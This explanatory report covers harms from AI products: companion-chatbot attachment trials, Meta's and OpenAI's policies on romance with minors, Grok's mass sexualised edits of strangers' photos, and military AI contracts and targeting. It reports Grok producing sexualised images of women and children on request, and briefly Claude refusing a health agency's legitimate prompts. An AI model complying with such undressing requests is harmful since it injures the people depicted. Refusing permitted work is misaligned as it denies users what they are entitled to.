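These effects are causal, but the live chats compared two versions of GPT-4o with opposite instructions, one to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified. The experiment shows that the chatbot's stance changes people's minds, but not how they would have felt after talking to an even-handed chatbot or to nobody. Part of the gap may come from the critical version making people more contrite. The researchers also measured intentions stated straight after one conversation and didn't check who apologised.

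### A month of use

Dependence takes longer to develop. The best experiment on it so far is reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute. They wanted to change how strongly a chatbot seeks a relationship without changing anything else. They identified a pattern in the internal activity of Llama-3.1-70B that corresponds to relationship-seeking behaviour, which includes simulated emotion, claims of lived experience and personal disclosures. They then added or subtracted the pattern to make five versions, from cold and formal to very warm, much as a drug trial uses several doses.

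They then randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of the versions. Participants talked to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, about either personal matters or politics. On a 100-point scale, people at first found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth session. The difference in attachment, however, grew over the month. People with the warmer versions were sadder when conversations ended, by 6 points on average. They also became more interested in having an AI companion in future. Yet the warmth had no detectable effect on their emotional health, loneliness or social contact.

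Kirk and colleagues describe this as wanting the chatbot more while liking it less. About 23% of participants fitted that pattern. Roughly one more person showed it for every 23 who got a warm version instead of a cold one, or for every 11 when warmth came with personal conversations. Moderate warmth had the strongest effects, and people were somewhat put off by the warmest version. On the researchers' scale, where the unmodified model is 0 and the warmest version is 1, attachment peaked at around 0.5. The median model released in 2025 was at 0.28, and models had been getting warmer each year.

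Because participants were randomly assigned to versions, earlier loneliness can't explain the difference in attachment. The evidence for attachment is mostly self-reported, though. When participants could choose to spend time on a final goodbye, 44% did, but on average they said goodbye to the warm versions no more often than to the cold ones. Participants also used the chatbot for only ten minutes a day, so the trial provides little evidence about people who talk to a companion for hours.

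OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, in a trial reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. But participants chose how long to talk, and their averages ranged from 1 to 28 minutes a day. Those who talked longer were lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable at the end of the trial, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels.

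This is only a correlation, and people whose month was going badly may have turned to ChatGPT more. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) lists the research questions that the team registered in advance, which concerned voice and topic rather than time spent. Everyone in the trial also used a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether ChatGPT left people lonelier than no chatbot would have.

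The trial does establish that design affects use. People given the expressive voice talked for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for those given text. Voice users were also slightly less lonely and less dependent than text users who talked for the same length of time, although this advantage shrank with longer use. This second result is less certain because voice made people talk longer, so comparing only people with equal use undoes some of the randomisation.

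*Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed people over a longer period and found that sustained AI companionship predicted less contact with other people and, through that, lower well-being. The longer period shows the order of events, which a single survey cannot, but it doesn't rule out a third cause, such as a bereavement or a move to a new city.

Together, the experiments provide good evidence that companies can design chatbots to increase use and attachment without improving users' lives. The evidence that chatbots make the average user lonelier is much weaker.

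### Meta's written rules

In August 2025 Jeff Horwitz of Reuters published parts of an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages, *GenAI: Content Risk Standards*. It listed behaviours that staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the company's chatbots. These included engaging a child in "romantic or sensual" conversations. The standards did not allow chatbots to describe children under 13 as sexually desirable. They also stated that acceptable answers were not necessarily ideal.

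Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the document. The company confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages after Reuters asked about them. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called the examples erroneous and inconsistent with Meta's policies, and acknowledged that such conversations should never have been allowed.

It is hard to see how the passages could be inconsistent with policy when the document was the policy, or at least the version people were working from. Stone's account is more plausible if it means the reviewers approved a very long document without thinking hard about each example. That would be closer to negligence than to knowledge, as the *Model Penal Code* defines them. Still, somebody wrote an example involving a child and marked it acceptable, so the possibility had occurred to at least one person.

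Horwitz also reported, citing people familiar with the meetings, that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had scolded managers for being too cautious with companions and complained that safety restrictions had made them boring. In January 2026 Reuters described internal messages that New Mexico's attorney general had filed in a lawsuit against the company. In early 2024 Meta's head of child safety policy had objected to letting adults create romantic characters under 18, and the company's global head of safety had agreed. Another employee wrote that staff had pushed for a way for parents to turn the chatbots off, and that managers had refused, citing a decision by Zuckerberg. The evidence of what Zuckerberg decided is second-hand, and Meta accused the state of cherry-picking. But the messages show that warnings had reached senior people more than a year before the press reported the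 problem.

After the August report, Meta began training its chatbots to avoid romantic conversations with teenagers. In January 2026 it announced it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters while it built a new version with parental controls.

### Character.AI's reversal

Character.AI let people talk to characters that other users had created, including fictional heroes, therapists and romantic partners. Its founders had been engineers at Google, where they built a chatbot that the company declined to release. One of them, Noam Shazeer, later said that large companies considered launching anything fun too risky for their brands. Character.AI opened its service to teenagers from the age of 13.

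Such a product appeals to users because the character stays in role, remembers them and is always available. A disclaimer told users that everything the characters said was made up. That may do little to protect a lonely 14-year-old, since people can become attached to a character they know is fictional.

Character.AI introduced a separate model for teenagers in December 2024, two months after the mother of a boy who had killed himself sued the company. The model had stricter limits on romantic content, and the company also added a reminder after an hour of use. In October 2025 it announced that it would bar people under 18 from open-ended conversations with its characters from 25 November, and limit them to two hours a day until then. It cited recent news reports and questions from regulators, and said it was being more conservative than its peers.

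With reminders and better filters, the company had treated its product as sound but in need of limits. When it finally withdrew open-ended chat for minors, while keeping it for adults, it in effect conceded that it could not make the central feature safe enough for minors, or could not convince others that it had. The company had said that minors made up under 10% of its users, so it could make the change more easily than a service for schoolchildren could have.

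### OpenAI's adult mode

OpenAI planned to allow sexual content in ChatGPT but held the capability back. Sam Altman announced in October 2025 that ChatGPT would allow erotica for age-verified adults, on the principle that the company should "treat adult users like adults". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, Altman had not told the company's staff first.

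That same month, OpenAI had introduced a council of eight outside experts on well-being, which it said included psychologists and a former paediatrician. The Wall Street Journal later reported that all eight had warned against the plan. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*, they expected some users to become unhealthily dependent on ChatGPT and minors to find ways to access the feature. One adviser, thinking of people who had killed themselves after becoming attached to the chatbot, said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". The company continued working on a text-only version of the feature.

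At one point OpenAI's age-prediction system mistook about 12% of minors for adults. With around 100 million users under 18 each week, that error rate would have let in about 12 million minors as adults.

OpenAI delayed the feature twice and then shelved it indefinitely in March 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). The company said it wanted to study the effects of explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding, Android Authority reports. The Financial Times' anonymous sources, cited in heise online's *OpenAI also buries plans for ChatGPT adult mode*, said that criticism from investors and resistance inside the company were decisive, and that the feature would have added little to the business anyway. Both accounts could be true. But the advisers' unanimous warning did not stop the project by itself, and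 OpenAI might not have dropped a feature with the same risks and a large expected profit. In September 2026 the plan still had no launch date, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

In August 2026 OpenAI began moving every user it identified as under 18 to a version of ChatGPT that uses no romantic language and doesn't imply that it has feelings, as Constantin (2026) describes in *ChatGPT for Teens*. The columnist Mike Elgan (2026), in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*, took this as an admission that the company knows which features are harmful, can switch them off and keeps them for adults because they are profitable. The launch shows that OpenAI can try to switch them off, but not why it keeps them for adults. The company might sincerely think that adults can handle a chatbot that sounds affectionate.

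The switch may also not work well. In October 2026 the child-safety group Common Sense Media tested the teen version and called it an unacceptable risk. *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that it failed in five key areas, and *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) adds that some of the promised safeguards did not work as described. Such a failure is a malfunction, but releasing a safeguard to millions of teenagers before it works is a capability decision.

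### How well the defences hold up

Companies and their supporters make four main arguments for these products, and some are better than others.

Companions comfort people, at least in the short run. De Freitas and colleagues cite their own earlier research in which talking to a companion relieved loneliness, apparently because people felt heard. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, warm chatbots improved people's mood right after a conversation, but the effect faded over the weeks and there was no measurable benefit to their health. Because the trial recruited a cross-section of the public, its averages could hide a real benefit to very isolated people, serious harm to a few, or both. Anyone who wants to ban companions for adults should take the possible benefit seriously, and anyone who wants to sell them without safeguards should do the same with the possible harm.

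It seems right in general that adults should be free to choose, and most participants in the month-long trial did not show the pattern of wanting more while liking less.

The argument from user choice is weaker when the design works against that choice, for example when people say they are leaving but stay because the chatbot hints at a secret. Using a warm chatbot also increased people's desire for one, so the design partly shaped their later preferences. The argument does not apply to minors, whom companies still can't reliably tell apart from adults.

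Heavy users may have been lonely already, which is a strong objection to the OpenAI and MIT trial. Loneliness at the start was by far the best predictor of loneliness at the end, and adjusting for it can't capture what happened to people during the month. The objection doesn't answer the randomised results on attachment, flattery or goodbyes. Even where it is correct, a company that knows its heaviest users are often lonely has more reason to be careful with them.

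Companies also say that they don't optimise for time spent. OpenAI wrote in August 2025, in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*, that it cared less about time or clicks than about whether people had done what they came to do. The claim about time may well be accurate, but OpenAI still tracked return visits, a measure that can also reward flattery and attachment. The claim would be false for Chai, whose researchers openly set out to make conversations longer. Other companies could support the claim by publishing what their reward signals and A/B tests measure. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) notes that AI companies rarely define addiction or monitor for it on their platforms.

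A company could reward something else without making its product less useful. Participants in Kirk and colleagues' trial found the cold versions just as helpful as the warm ones, and liked them better as the weeks went by. But participants clearly preferred the warm versions on the first day, which is when most companies collect the ratings they train on.

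## Image tools that undress people: the case of Grok

An image editor can also hurt people who have never used it, because anyone can upload a photograph of them, whereas a companion chatbot mostly affects the person who chose to talk to it. In the winter of 2025–26, users of the social network X used Elon Musk's chatbot Grok to edit photographs of women and children to show them in bikinis, transparent clothes and sexual poses. Grok's maker, xAI, has had the same parent company as X since March 2025.

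### How Grok came to edit strangers' photographs

The Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), which reports the findings of an investigation under Canadian privacy law, gives the fullest history of the feature. xAI added image generation to Grok in August 2024, using another company's model, and switched to its own model that December. At this stage, other people could see an image only if the user shared it.

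In March 2025 xAI let people request images from @Grok, an account that answers in public on X, and about a month later it let them ask the account to edit pictures. Anyone could reply to a stranger's photo with an instruction, and the altered version would appear in the same thread. xAI had carried out a privacy impact assessment, a study of a product's risks to personal information, for Grok in general but not for @Grok. It reasoned that the account only gave people another way to reach existing functions. This was true of the data processing, but a fake picture does more damage in public than in private. xAI could have kept the results private, or let people edit only photos they had posted themselves.

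In May 2025, reports began to surface that users were having Grok edit photos of women to show them in lingerie and bikinis. The problem was now public, and xAI could have blocked such requests while there were still few of them. Instead it kept expanding the feature. In July it introduced Grok Imagine, a model that better preserved the face in the original photo. In August it added a "spicy mode" that allowed full nudity on the Grok website, according to *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief by the European non-profit AI Forensics. Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of that year, according to internal documents cited in Vergnolle's *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026). On 23 and 24 December xAI added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including those posted by other people.

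### From the first alarm to the block

X and xAI told the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that they learned of the non-consensual images on 28 December. The same day, the @Grok account posted an apology for a sexualised picture of two girls who looked between 12 and 16. The companies started a crisis protocol, searched for offending posts and took action against the users responsible. They left image editing on, although they could have turned it off until they had fixed it.

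Three days later Musk posted a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, and interest in the feature surged. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in the New York Times article *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that @Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between 31 December and 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine days. Musk's post advertised the feature while his own staff were dealing with the abuse, though a joke about himself doesn't show that he wanted strangers undressed. On 6 January X's head of product announced record engagement without mentioning the images.

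On 8–9 January X limited image generation through @Grok to paying subscribers, but the Grok website and app stayed open to everyone. AI Forensics objected that X had made money from the restriction when it could have removed the capability. *Grok'd*, an analysis by the Centre for Information Resilience, saw some use in the paywall because payment details make abusers easier to trace and keep out, though the details only help if someone acts on them.

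xAI says that on 8 January it also stopped @Grok from answering prompts for sexualised images of identifiable people, and that it extended the block to every version of Grok on 14 January. On the 14th, X announced that @Grok would no longer produce images of real people in revealing clothing.

The evidence supports the claim about @Grok. AI Forensics found that the share of its images showing people in minimal clothing fell from about half to under 10% by 13–14 January. A paywall would reduce the number of images but would not obviously change the share so much, so the filters probably worked. The claim about the other versions is much harder to believe. Conger and colleagues found that @Grok now largely ignored requests for bikinis, though it still produced leotards and one-piece swimsuits, while the website and app went on making sexual images. Nine reporters tested the chatbot after the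 new curbs for Reuters' *Elon Musk’s Grok still produces sexualised images at times*, and they got such images even after warning it that the subjects did not consent.

X was also slow to remove the old images. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, had found sexualised pictures of children in a sample of Grok's output, and 29% of them were still on X on 15 January, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

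### Counting the images

Press reports cited by the Canadian Commissioner put Grok's output at over 6,000 sexualised images an hour. A count of @Grok's images over 24 hours gave about 6,700 an hour, 84 times as many as the five largest deepfake websites combined. Other researchers measured longer periods. CCDH extrapolated from a random sample to all of @Grok's images, and The Decoder reported the results in *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a study for AI Forensics, collected images without filtering for content and used a Google model to describe them.

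| Count | Period | Images examined | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24-hour count | 5–6 January | One day of @Grok's output | Sexually suggestive or nudified images | About 6,700 an hour |
| Conger and colleagues | 31 December–8 January | 525,000, from 1–7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million |
| CCDH | 29 December–8 January | 20,000 | Sexualised images of women, men or children | 65%, or about 3 million |
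| Bouchaud | 25 December–1 January | 20,000 | People in minimal clothing | 53% |

The Times' estimate averages about 8,300 images an hour over its period, and CCDH's averages about 11,400. The periods mostly overlap, so the gap probably comes from different definitions. The Times counted only women and aimed to be conservative, while CCDH included men and children and counted anyone in underwear or swimwear. The 24-hour count may be lower because it missed the peak. Firstpost reports that Peryton Intelligence, a digital forensics firm, dated the peak to 2 January, with nearly 200,000 requests. Peryton must have been counting something narrower, since the Times' total averages about 490,000 images a day. Bouchaud's sample ends before most of the surge and gives a share rather than a total.

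The figures for children are less certain. In Bouchaud's sample, 2% of the images showed someone who appeared to be 18 or younger, most of them not in minimal clothing. Bouchaud checked these images by hand and found 30 of young women or girls in minimal clothing, or 0.15% of the sample. CCDH found 101 sexualised images of children, or 0.5% of its sample, and scaled this up to about 23,000. With so few cases, the true figure could be roughly 19,000 to 28,000 from chance alone, and judging age from a picture adds more error.

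None of these totals is a count of non-consensual images. CCDH did not look at the original photos or the prompts, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*, so its 3 million may include pictures that people edited of themselves, though these were probably a minority. In a separate collection of 50,000 posts mentioning @Grok, Bouchaud found that 95% were replies, and that in 97.5% of those replies the person tagging Grok had not written the original post. This evidence is indirect because many of the posts only asked Grok a question.

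### The Canadian findings

The Privacy Commissioner of Canada concluded in June 2026 that both companies had broken the law. They had no valid consent from the people in the pictures, and a reasonable person would not consider it appropriate to use personal information in this way.

At launch, xAI checked Grok's prompts and outputs for words such as "child" and compared images with lists of known child abuse material. These lists only cover images already in circulation, so they could not catch new ones made by Grok. In its assessment, xAI foresaw that people might make realistic pictures for sexual exploitation or blackmail, but it considered only a few bad actors, not large numbers of ordinary users. It hoped to deter these bad actors by limiting how much people could do without logging in, and it rated the periodic generation of sexualised deepfakes as a "low" risk.

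X had assessed the privacy risks of the December 2024 model but did not update the assessment to cover Grok Imagine until March 2026, eight months after Grok Imagine came out. In the update, X presented the events of December 2025 as evidence that its incident response worked. The Commissioner disagreed because the companies had taken more than ten days to introduce technical limits.

X also said its measures had cut "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" by about half, but it did not give the original number. xAI could not estimate how many harmful deepfakes its website and app had produced because it had no reliable way to count them. Like OpenAI with sycophancy, xAI was not measuring the harm that most worried its critics.

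The Commissioner recommended that the companies suspend Grok Imagine everywhere until they could show that their safeguards worked. They refused, arguing that new filters and further limits on non-paying users made this unnecessary. They agreed to the other recommendations:

- a formal process for anticipating privacy problems in new products
- yearly audits by an independent third party
- evidence that they look for sexualised deepfakes proactively, and not only after an incident
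- a progress report on user warnings, complaint handling and testing before release.

They also promised quarterly reports with statistics, but rejected the findings. The Commissioner recorded the complaint as well-founded and not resolved. The refusal carried no immediate penalty. In a news release, the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (2026) said the office cannot issue orders, and asked for the power to issue them and to impose fines.

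### Britain, Ireland and the European Union

Regulators that can fine X have taken longer. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened a case on 12 January 2026. Its case page, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026), listed the case as still open on 14 October, with no provisional finding and another update due by the end of the year. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In October Ofcom narrowed the case to X's duties over illegal content. It had found a fault in X's age checks for pornography, but X corrected it, and the fault was not directly connected to the reports about Grok.

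Ofcom decided in February that xAI itself was outside its jurisdiction (Digital Policy Alert, 2026). Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains that Britain's Online Safety Act applies to a chatbot only if it lets users interact with each other, provides search or produces pornographic material. The same picture may therefore break the rules on X but not on Grok's website. Britain's data protection regulator has a separate investigation into both companies.

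The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced a formal investigation on 26 January. The Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create, and to report on a new feature before launch if it could seriously change those risks. The case was still undecided on 3 December, the week an EU ban on AI undressing tools took effect. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports had assessed Grok, and that one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X should have included Grok in the reports because it is either part of X or a related system.

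PPC Land's *Europe confronts X over Grok risks* reports that Ireland's media regulator is taking part in the Commission's case. The country's data protection authority opened its own inquiry in February, and by early March Irish police had 244 investigations into Grok images, about half of them involving child sexual abuse material.

Indonesia and Malaysia acted faster, blocking Grok within two weeks of the surge. Malaysia restored access on 23 January, after X announced its new safeguards. We can't tell how much the blocks contributed to that change, because many other governments were also pressing X by then.

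### Who answers for the prompt?

X and xAI argued in Canada that "users bear primary responsibility for the content that they generate". They said the user who types the prompt is the one collecting and using the victim's photo. They blamed the surge on "adversarial users" who got around the filters with harmless-looking words such as "paint" and "floss". Musk had similarly posted on 3 January that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it.

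The user deserves blame for choosing the victim and what to do to her. We don't usually hold the makers of photo-editing software responsible for what their customers do with it, but that software runs on the customer's computer, where its maker can't block a particular edit. Grok runs on xAI's servers, so xAI could have blocked any request. xAI's own account then published the result. The company told the Commissioner that @Grok is in many ways "like any other user account on X". If so, xAI posted millions of these pictures as a user, and Musk's warning should apply to it too.

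Many users didn't need to circumvent anything, though circumvention explains some of the images. Bouchaud found people replying to teenagers' photos with instructions such as "put her in a tiny black bikini", and Grok complied. It's also unclear whether all of this went against xAI's intentions and so counted as misuse. The xAI policy cited in the Canadian case banned showing people "in a pornographic manner", which doesn't obviously cover a bikini.

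The Commissioner rejected the companies' defence because they built the tool, ran it as a business and made informed decisions about how to deploy it. Samra, a lawyer at Gowling WLG, interprets the decision to mean that developers may be held responsible for foreseeable misuse as well as intended uses. Courts hearing private suits against xAI may reach a different conclusion.

xAI had foreseen the misuse in writing, although it badly misjudged the scale. By the standards of the *Model Penal Code*, that makes the launch look negligent or reckless, depending on what the decision-makers knew. The period after 28 December looks worse. The Times and CCDH both started counting after that date, so the companies already knew of the problem, by their own account, when @Grok posted the millions of images in those estimates.

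Vergnolle says xAI removed or never built guardrails for the sake of "speed, edginess, and market value". Spicy mode and the tiny safety team are consistent with this motive but don't prove it. Both companies deny intending to produce sexualised images of identifiable people.

### What blocking would have cost

xAI removed most of the problem from @Grok in about two weeks, so blocking was clearly feasible there. Much of the abuse was easy to recognise. CIR collected 1,625 abusive requests from a single hour on 7 January, and more than half used similar or repeated wording that had no purpose except to undress or degrade someone. CIR had searched by keyword, which probably inflates that share. Users also adapt. On 9 January its analysts needed only 15 minutes to find two workarounds that people were using to make child sexual abuse material.

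A check on the finished image is harder to evade than a check on the prompt. Bouchaud checked 20,000 images with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a ready-made model, and the Times checked 525,000 with two models. xAI could have run a similar check before @Grok posted each image, and it also had the original photo to compare it with.

Among rival tools at the time, ChatGPT filtered unsafe prompts before generating an image, and Google's Nano Banana prohibited sexually explicit content. Both also labelled their images as AI-made, though a label does little to protect the woman depicted. CIR observes that these tools were "far less visibly abused at scale", but neither replied publicly under strangers' photos, so outsiders had no comparable way to count the abuse. The comparison therefore supports keeping results private more than it supports any particular filter.

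A ban on all edits of real people would have blocked many ordinary uses, such as removing a passer-by from a holiday photo, repairing an old family portrait, trying out a haircut or making fun of a politician. In Bouchaud's sample, 94% of the images showed a person, so a complete ban might have ended most of what people were using @Grok for.

Blocking only the edits that undress or sexualise people would have sacrificed far less. It would still have prevented some legitimate uses, such as adults making revealing pictures of themselves or shops showing customers how swimwear would look on them. Grok had no way to check consent, and the Commissioner accepted that checking might be impractical on an open service. The Commissioner also thought the companies could have built in safeguards from the start at comparable cost and with comparable benefits. The findings include no figures for this,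 but X's conduct supports it, since X adopted such a block in January and kept the editor running.

Even a filter that stopped 95% of 3 million images would have missed 150,000. xAI could also have limited whose pictures @Grok would edit, for instance to those posted by the person asking. People could still have saved a stranger's photo and reposted it, but @Grok would no longer have put the altered version directly under the original.

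## Systems for armies, police and surveillance

Armies buy targeting software to find people and sometimes to kill them, so a company that sells it can't say it wasn't built for harm, as X and xAI could say that Grok wasn't built to undress strangers. Much of this intended harm may be lawful. The dispute is over which harms the law allows and whether the supplier may set its own limits.

A supplier first decides whether to sell. If it does, its contract can forbid some uses, and it can train the model to refuse certain requests or add filters that block them. It also decides how to deliver the model. If it runs the model on servers it controls, it can watch for forbidden uses, but if it hands over a copy, it may never learn how the customer uses it.

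### Google's pledge

In 2018 Google said it would not renew its contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, after an outcry over the work. Days later its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published principles that listed applications the company would not pursue. Data Center Dynamics quotes the list as including weapons and other technologies "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury", and reports that it also included surveillance that violated international norms.

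The wording left Google a lot of discretion. The principal purpose of software that picks out vehicles in drone footage is to recognise vehicles, even if a commander then decides which ones to bomb. According to CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance*, Pichai did not specify how anyone would hold Google to the principles, and the company planned to continue non-combat military work such as search and rescue.

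Google removed the list on 4 February 2025, after more than six years. Only the risk of embarrassment stood in its way. Love, Solon and Alba (2025) report in *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles* that a spokesperson responded to their questions with a blog post arguing that "democracies should lead in AI development". That is a reason to work with democratic governments, but it doesn't explain why Google dropped its limit on surveillance that violates international norms, since a democracy could presumably respect that limit. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts of up to $200 million each to Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

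### Anthropic's two limits

US intelligence and defence agencies had been using Claude, Anthropic's language model, since 2024. The terms for military customers allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the ones on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The fullest account of what followed is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

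Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given the possible consequences of a mistake. His argument against surveillance was partly legal. According to Tom's Hardware's summary, he argued that the government can buy Americans' personal data from brokers and have AI combine it into a profile of each person without a warrant. In Anthropic's view, existing law was not written with this in mind.

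On 24 February 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, met Amodei and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised them. Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, the Pentagon would declare the company a "supply chain risk", or might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats are inconsistent, since the first implies that the company is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it.

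Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its technology, with a transition of up to six months, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning Emil Michael, the official who had written the case for it, emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" on the contract they were still negotiating.

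### What the suppliers could enforce

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day of Trump's order. OpenAI argued in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) that its deal had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's. The two deals differ in what they forbid and in how the supplier could detect a violation.

| | Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon | OpenAI's agreement |
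|---|---|---|
| Weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No independent direction of autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control |
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional domestic surveillance of US persons, "consistent with applicable laws" |
| Delivery | Anthropic hands the model to the Pentagon or a contractor | Cloud only, with safety filters that OpenAI runs |
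| Blocking | Training, plus a monitor that records risk scores but can't intervene | Training, plus filters that OpenAI can update |
| What the supplier sees | Neither the prompts nor the risk scores | Enough, according to OpenAI, to check for itself that the Pentagon respects the limits |

Anthropic had firmer wording but no technical means of enforcing it. OpenAI has more control over the model, but its contract forbids less. The weapons clause, for example, bans only what existing rules already ban, and the Pentagon writes some of those rules. OpenAI replies that the contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today, so loosening them later would not change what it forbids. The clause on testing autonomous systems cites a dated Pentagon directive, but the wording on human control gives no date, so a court might not accept OpenAI's reading of it.

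On 2 March OpenAI published an amendment that extended the surveillance ban to personal data bought from companies, the practice Amodei had warned about. Under the amendment, intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would also need a new agreement. The word "intentionally" remains a weak point, because a system can collect a lot about Americans while searching for someone else. The contract also allows domestic law enforcement to the extent that existing law does.

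OpenAI is confident that its models can't power fully autonomous weapons, because such weapons would need a model on the device. This seems right for a drone that has to keep working when the enemy jams its signal. But a model in the cloud can help choose targets for a person to approve, and neither company's published terms forbid that.

Training a model to refuse has drawbacks too. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, used the standard commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this. A refusal that makes sense for an anonymous member of the public can hinder a government scientist's work, which is one reason to give such customers a model with fewer refusals and restrict their use by contract instead.

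A supplier that cannot see how its model is used can find out only by asking, and Anthropic's questions became part of the case against it. In his memo, Michael complained that the company's leadership had questioned the use of its technology in a military operation. Media reports in the court record identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president in January 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use.

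### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August 2026, finding that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it. No one disputed the evidence that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model after delivery. Lin also accepted that the Pentagon was free to buy from someone else.

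On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other designation by two votes to one, under a 2018 law that defines supply chain risk more broadly. The majority reasoned that Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training, and that the Pentagon can't keep using old versions forever. It concluded that Anthropic could therefore "manipulate" what Claude would do for the military, and it did not need to find a hidden off switch to reach that conclusion. It also held that Anthropic's motives didn't matter under this law.

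By this reasoning, a company's ordinary choice about what its model will refuse can count as a security risk. Every developer makes such choices, including OpenAI, which says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety filters. Anthropic differed by refusing a contract term. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

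Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the request was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to rehear it. The exclusion stands for now. Anthropic has told the court it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, which gives other suppliers a rough idea of what a refusal might cost them.

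### Maven and the school in Minab

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, the day after Trump's order, when the military had barely begun to phase out Claude. American forces planned strikes with the Maven Smart System. The data company Palantir now builds Maven, which grew out of the project Google had left. The system combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other sources into one picture of the battlefield. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports a talk in which the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, explained that Maven also suggests which unit should strike a target and how. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* says that Maven shortens hours or days of planning to minutes.

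That morning at least one American missile hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab, according to the Associated Press (2026). The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Air Force Times reports that the school was once inside the base's perimeter, but satellite images show a wall between them by 2016, and the school had its own website. Iranian state media said 168 children and 14 adults died, according to KEYT, while Bloomberg's investigation found that at least 123 children died.

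The only accounts of what went wrong inside the military come from officials who spoke to reporters, mostly anonymously. In March they told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which looked like an ordinary human one. The target data was out of date. According to a Los Angeles Times report summarised by The Decoder, an analyst had flagged changes at the site in 2019, but the note never reached the people choosing targets because their systems weren't connected.

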